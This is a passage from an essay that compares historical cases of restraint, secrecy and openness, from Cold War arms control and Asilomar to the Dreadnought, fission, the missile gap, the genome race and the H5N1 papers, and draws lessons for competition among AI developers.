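Bush had little need for the weapons he gave up. After German reunification, the American short-range missiles in Europe had few plausible targets except allies and countries leaving the Soviet bloc, and the navy found nuclear weapons on ships a nuisance. As in 1963, the other side already had good reasons to reciprocate. A formal treaty could have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union would have dissolved by then.

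The drawback of moving quickly was that neither side had a right to inspect what the other had done. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its share. Outside estimates put Russia's remaining stock of shorter-range warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with a few hundred in the United States.

For AI developers, the most useful part of this case is the fear of losing control. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, every developer had reason to worry about its rivals' agents as well as its own. A developer that announced a specific safeguard and invited its rivals to adopt it could get a quick response if they already wanted an excuse to add it. It would have much less reason to expect them to give up a model their customers were waiting for.

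### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

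The people who asked for this pause included several of the few who could have done the experiments. Berg had already postponed one of his own. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

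All four premises were easy to satisfy. The scientists knew each other and published their work, so a violation would probably have come out by the time the violator tried to publish. Most depended on public money, which funders could withdraw. They also faced the hazard themselves, since a dangerous microbe might infect laboratory workers first. Everyone paused for seven months, so the leading scientists kept their lead.

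Restraint became harder once there was a product to sell. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech, a competing start-up, made its insulin gene from synthetic DNA, which NIH's guidelines restricted much less. The guidelines also didn't legally bind companies that took no federal money, though many chose to follow them.

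AI researchers have often looked back to Asilomar. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the moratorium as an example of researchers choosing not to pursue a technology at full speed. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at the same center and produced a list of principles, which Hassabis and Musk both endorsed. One principle is that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The list included no request to stop any work, whereas the biologists had named specific experiments and stopped doing them.

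### How the cases compare

The table scores each case on the four premises. The United States didn't hold back in the first case, so that row is a judgment about what would probably have happened if it had.

| Case | Rivals saw the restraint | They believed it | It changed their best reply | The restrained side stayed important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 (proposed only) | Probably | Probably not | Doubtful; a conditional pledge had a better chance | Yes |
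| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, but not preparations to resume | Partly | Yes, for almost three years | Yes |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly; both sides already wanted a treaty | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Yes | Often not | No, despite the treaty | Yes |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Yes | Mostly | Partly; both sides feared losing control | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

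Historians remember these cases partly because someone held back or nearly did, so they can't tell us how often restraint succeeds.

Every state in the table stayed important because it had other weapons. The United States could give up biological weapons and still threaten nuclear retaliation. An AI company has no comparable reserve. If it falls far enough behind, its customers and best researchers can leave, and it may not be able to raise the money to catch up.

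Restraint is harder for a company to sustain than for a state, because a company loses sales when it holds back a model, while a state saves money when it doesn't build a weapon. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their armed forces could do without, which would be like a company giving up a product that hardly anyone was buying.

The superpowers mainly had to watch each other, and even then France's tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to end the nuclear testing moratorium. American AI companies have several close rivals at home and others in China. The American companies can't sign treaties, and antitrust law may limit what they can promise each other. But their employees move between competitors and talk to journalists, so it would be harder for the companies to hide a large project for 20 years than it was for the Soviet government.

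The biologists' restraint was easier to enforce because they depended on public funders and on journals that could refuse their papers. AI companies depend on investors, chip makers and cloud providers, which could in principle apply similar pressure. But these businesses have little reason to ask AI companies to slow down, because they make money when those companies grow.

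## Past races shaped by what was published or kept secret

Rivals in earlier races also responded to what they learned about each other, whether or not anyone was holding back. In five well-documented cases, one side displayed an advance, published its findings, kept them secret or lied about them.

### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Britain had the world's largest navy in 1906, and its new battleship, HMS Dreadnought, made most of that navy obsolete. A typical battleship of the time carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns and could steam continuously at almost 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for older ships. Britain began with one ship of the new type, and navies soon measured their strength by how many of these ships they had.

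The Royal Navy displayed HMS Dreadnought's capability, launching the ship with great pomp and searchlights, while Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, kept its design secret (Ferreiro, *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*). William White, a former naval designer, complained at the time that nobody could hide such a large ship from professional eyes. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross thinks Fisher may have hoped to stun his rivals into hesitating by building the ship in just over a year instead of the usual two.

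Germany hesitated before building its first dreadnought. In April 1907, a British minister told Parliament that there had been "considerable delay" in starting the three large armored ships in Germany's 1906–07 program (Hansard, 1907). An MP later said that Germany had begun its first dreadnought, the Nassau, on July 22, 1907 (Hansard, *Naval Programmes*, 1908), about 21 months after Britain began its own. The minister didn't explain the delay, but the Germans probably needed time to redesign their ships, since they had not planned for so many heavy guns.

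Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval program, at first saw Dreadnought as a "golden opportunity" because both navies would be starting from zero. Germany then sped up to three large ships a year under a 1906 law and four a year under a 1908 law, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Britain built even faster. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, though Tirpitz had wanted to hold it to 1.5 to 1.

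Britain gave up much of its old naval lead and still won the race because it could outbuild Germany from a level start. Fisher had promised to save money, but by 1909 naval spending was rising toward unprecedented levels, according to 1914-1918-online. An AI developer that reveals a new approach, as OpenAI did with o1, takes a similar gamble if the approach reduces the advantage its earlier models gave it.

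Historians disagree about whether Dreadnought caused the naval race. John Brooks argues the ship needlessly provoked the rivalry Britain wanted to avoid. He thinks Britain could have kept making gradual improvements and relied on its shipyards to respond if another navy built something radical. Ross replies that Fisher cared more about a faster type of ship, the battlecruiser, and that Dreadnought was a logical step toward it. Other navies were also moving toward ships like Dreadnought, though Germany wasn't yet one of them.

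Germany began its naval challenge to Britain before HMS *Dreadnought* was built. *Race with No Finish Line* dates the start of the race to the German naval laws of 1898 and 1900, the second of which required a fleet of 38 battleships. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, also argues that Germany built its fleet to challenge Britain. Seligmann disagrees with historians who think the British navy worried more about France and Russia. Their view may be true of the years before 1906, but it doesn't explain why Britain later stationed all its dreadnoughts facing Germany. Germany probably already wanted to compete before *Dreadnought*, but the ship made competing look more promising.

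A rumor of secret building alarmed Britain more than Germany's open program had. Germany normally built ships to a published timetable. In early 1909, the British government received reports that materials for ships not due to be started until April 1909 had already been arriving in November 1908. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes the political crisis that followed. Britain responded with a massive building program. A published schedule can reassure rivals, but they may panic if they suspect the real one is secret and even five months faster.

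### Nuclear fission, 1939–45

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such findings to themselves. Weart reconstructs Szilard's attempt to achieve this from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

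Szilard and his friends tried to protect credit for discoveries, the scientists' main reward. Under their proposal, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiments at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay his group's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

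The plan failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the only other team doing comparable experiments. His team had already published the news that fission releases neutrons. In early April it refused to hold back its next result, an estimate of how many. Weart lists several reasons:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away.
- They feared that others would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power.
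- They doubted that everyone would obey the pact, which they had heard about only from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.
- An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery first, so they thought the secret was already out.

Columbia did hold back from publishing, but the people asking the French to do the same had little authority. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. Szilard's letter that month was vague. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered proposing that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter said only that some such step might be needed and that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. Weart thinks they might have taken it more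 seriously if the request had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on April 22. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to two of their ministries. Both countries then started official research programs, so the news of what was possible made rivals speed up.

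Silence might have delayed those programs by months, but probably not by years, since German chemists had helped discover fission and German physicists could do the same calculations. Open publication also helped the Americans. Lew Kowarski, a member of the French team, described the team's exchanges with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication" in an interview quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*.

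Secrecy worked better a year later. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The government took no part. Authors whose papers the committee held back could expect to publish them later with the original date.

The most valuable secret was a measurement Fermi and Herbert Anderson had made that spring, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, is more doubtful, because German army officials had evidence that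 purer carbon would work but thought it too expensive to make. Either way, keeping a method or a difficult measurement secret seems to have protected more than keeping the basic idea secret could have.

Even this censorship was incomplete. On June 15, 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium because they hadn't realized it mattered for fission. A developer can withhold a dangerous finding only if it recognizes the danger.

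The lack of publications was also a clue. In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because Americans had not responded at all to a discovery he had made with a colleague. Ptak quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

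Silence is revealing when people normally publish. Suppose Flerov thought there was a 10% chance of a secret bomb project, and that papers would disappear 90% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Their disappearance should have raised his estimate to 67%. AI developers now withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. If 60% of them would be silent anyway, silence would raise a rival's estimate of the chance of a secret project only from 10% to 14%.

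Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's interest to spies, who reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to an editor's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, both scientists and spies prodded Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. American secrecy kept methods from Germany better than it kept the project's existence from the Soviet Union.

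The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, began largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Germans had given up in 1942 on building one for the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

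Good news about a rival stops a race only if fear of that rival was the main reason for racing. By 1944, American leaders also wanted to defeat Japan, and some were thinking about the Soviet Union. According to Rotblat, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in March of that year that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Many of the scientists thought they were in an assurance game, as described in the first section, but their government wanted the bomb even if no one else was building it.

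In a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts as a possible precedent for early work on the dangers of AI. Haydn Belfield used the Manhattan Project and the missile gap in a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?*, to warn that AI researchers who think they must beat a reckless rival should first find out whether the rival is racing.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

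In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev then claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had hardly any ready to fire.

American intelligence agencies couldn't see how many missiles there were, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build if it tried.

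| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Even the last estimate was too high, since the true number in 1961 was about four. The United States already had dozens.

President Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes hadn't found the missiles. But the flights were secret and covered only part of the Soviet Union, so he couldn't use them to settle the public argument. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. From August 1960, American Corona satellites photographed far more Soviet territory, and by September 1961 analysts had drastically cut their estimates of Soviet missiles. In October, Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United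 States was well ahead.

The United States sped up its missile program because of false information, but didn't scale it back once the information was corrected. The Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the missile gap didn't exist. Robert McNamara, its defense secretary, said in 1967 that he had needed to insure against a possible Soviet buildup, and that the United States had ended up with a larger force than it needed. The Air Force had wanted even more missiles, and Kennedy would have found it hard to tell voters that he was building fewer than Eisenhower had planned.

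Khrushchev had boasted to look strong without paying for a large missile force. After Gilpatric's speech he could no longer bluff, and many historians think this was one reason he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then paid for a real race against a larger American force, and matched the American number of ICBMs by about the end of the decade.

Belfield points out that Americans, including the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, sincerely believed the United States was behind the Soviet Union. AI developers face a similar problem if they judge a rival by its announcements or by what it could build with its chips. An outside evaluator could provide some of the kind of evidence that the satellites did, but Eisenhower's experience suggests that rivals and voters need to be able to see it too.

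### The human genome, 1996–2001

The Human Genome Project was an international, mostly public effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In February 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of sequence online automatically, preferably within 24 hours. Under these Bermuda principles, laboratories released their results long before publishing papers on them. This helped them avoid duplicating each other's work and made the genome harder to patent.

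The Human Genome Project's public release of its data helped a competitor. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years using a faster method. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes. It could download everything the public project produced, but the public project couldn't use Celera's data. Celera's published genome combined its own data, which covered the genome about five times over, with public data that covered it about three times.

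The public project responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. That autumn, American officials set a target of a rough draft by the end of 2001, and in March 1999 they moved it forward to the spring of 2000. Openness reduced what Celera could gain, but it also gave the public project a reason to go faster, because its leaders thought Celera couldn't keep to itself any stretch of the genome that they published first.

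They had some reason to worry. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had held for a time with genes that were public from the start, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project sequenced it too, so the public project's speed limited the damage.

On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, though neither side had finished. Agreeing to share the credit removed much of each side's reason to rush out a result first. The two sides published separate papers in February 2001, and the public project completed its more accurate version in 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

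Of the five cases, this one is closest to the argument for publishing AI methods. Gan's result, that developers slow down if they publish every finding immediately, holds only if they all publish. Here only one side published, and both raced. The haste did little harm because the main danger was a draft full of gaps, but a race to build powerful AI could end much worse.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

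The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to find out whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that someone would copy the work or that a modified virus would escape.

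In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods, the first time it had made such a request. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September, so other scientists knew that a few mutations were enough and had a good idea of how to look for them. The board could still protect the exact methods but could not hide that they existed, and OpenAI later had the same difficulty with GPT-2.

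The board wanted public health officials and other scientists with a good reason to see the full papers. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and American officials struggled to find a lawful way to share the details with selected people abroad. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board changed its mind. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

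The scientists' own response slowed the work more. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They extended it until January 2013, while governments drew up rules. As at Asilomar, the people who stopped included those in the lead, and they depended on public funders who might have stopped them anyway. The halt shows that leading researchers can agree to pause when a danger becomes public, but we can't tell from it how much of their caution was voluntary.

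It also didn't settle the argument about the research. After accidents with other microbes at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for new work of this kind from October 2014 until December 2017.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers have borrowed too much from software security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it, and should learn from a wider range of fields. Biology is a useful comparison because there may be no quick fix for a danger that a paper reveals. But misusing a paper on H5N1 still requires a laboratory, the virus and considerable skill, while anyone who downloads an AI model's weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run it.
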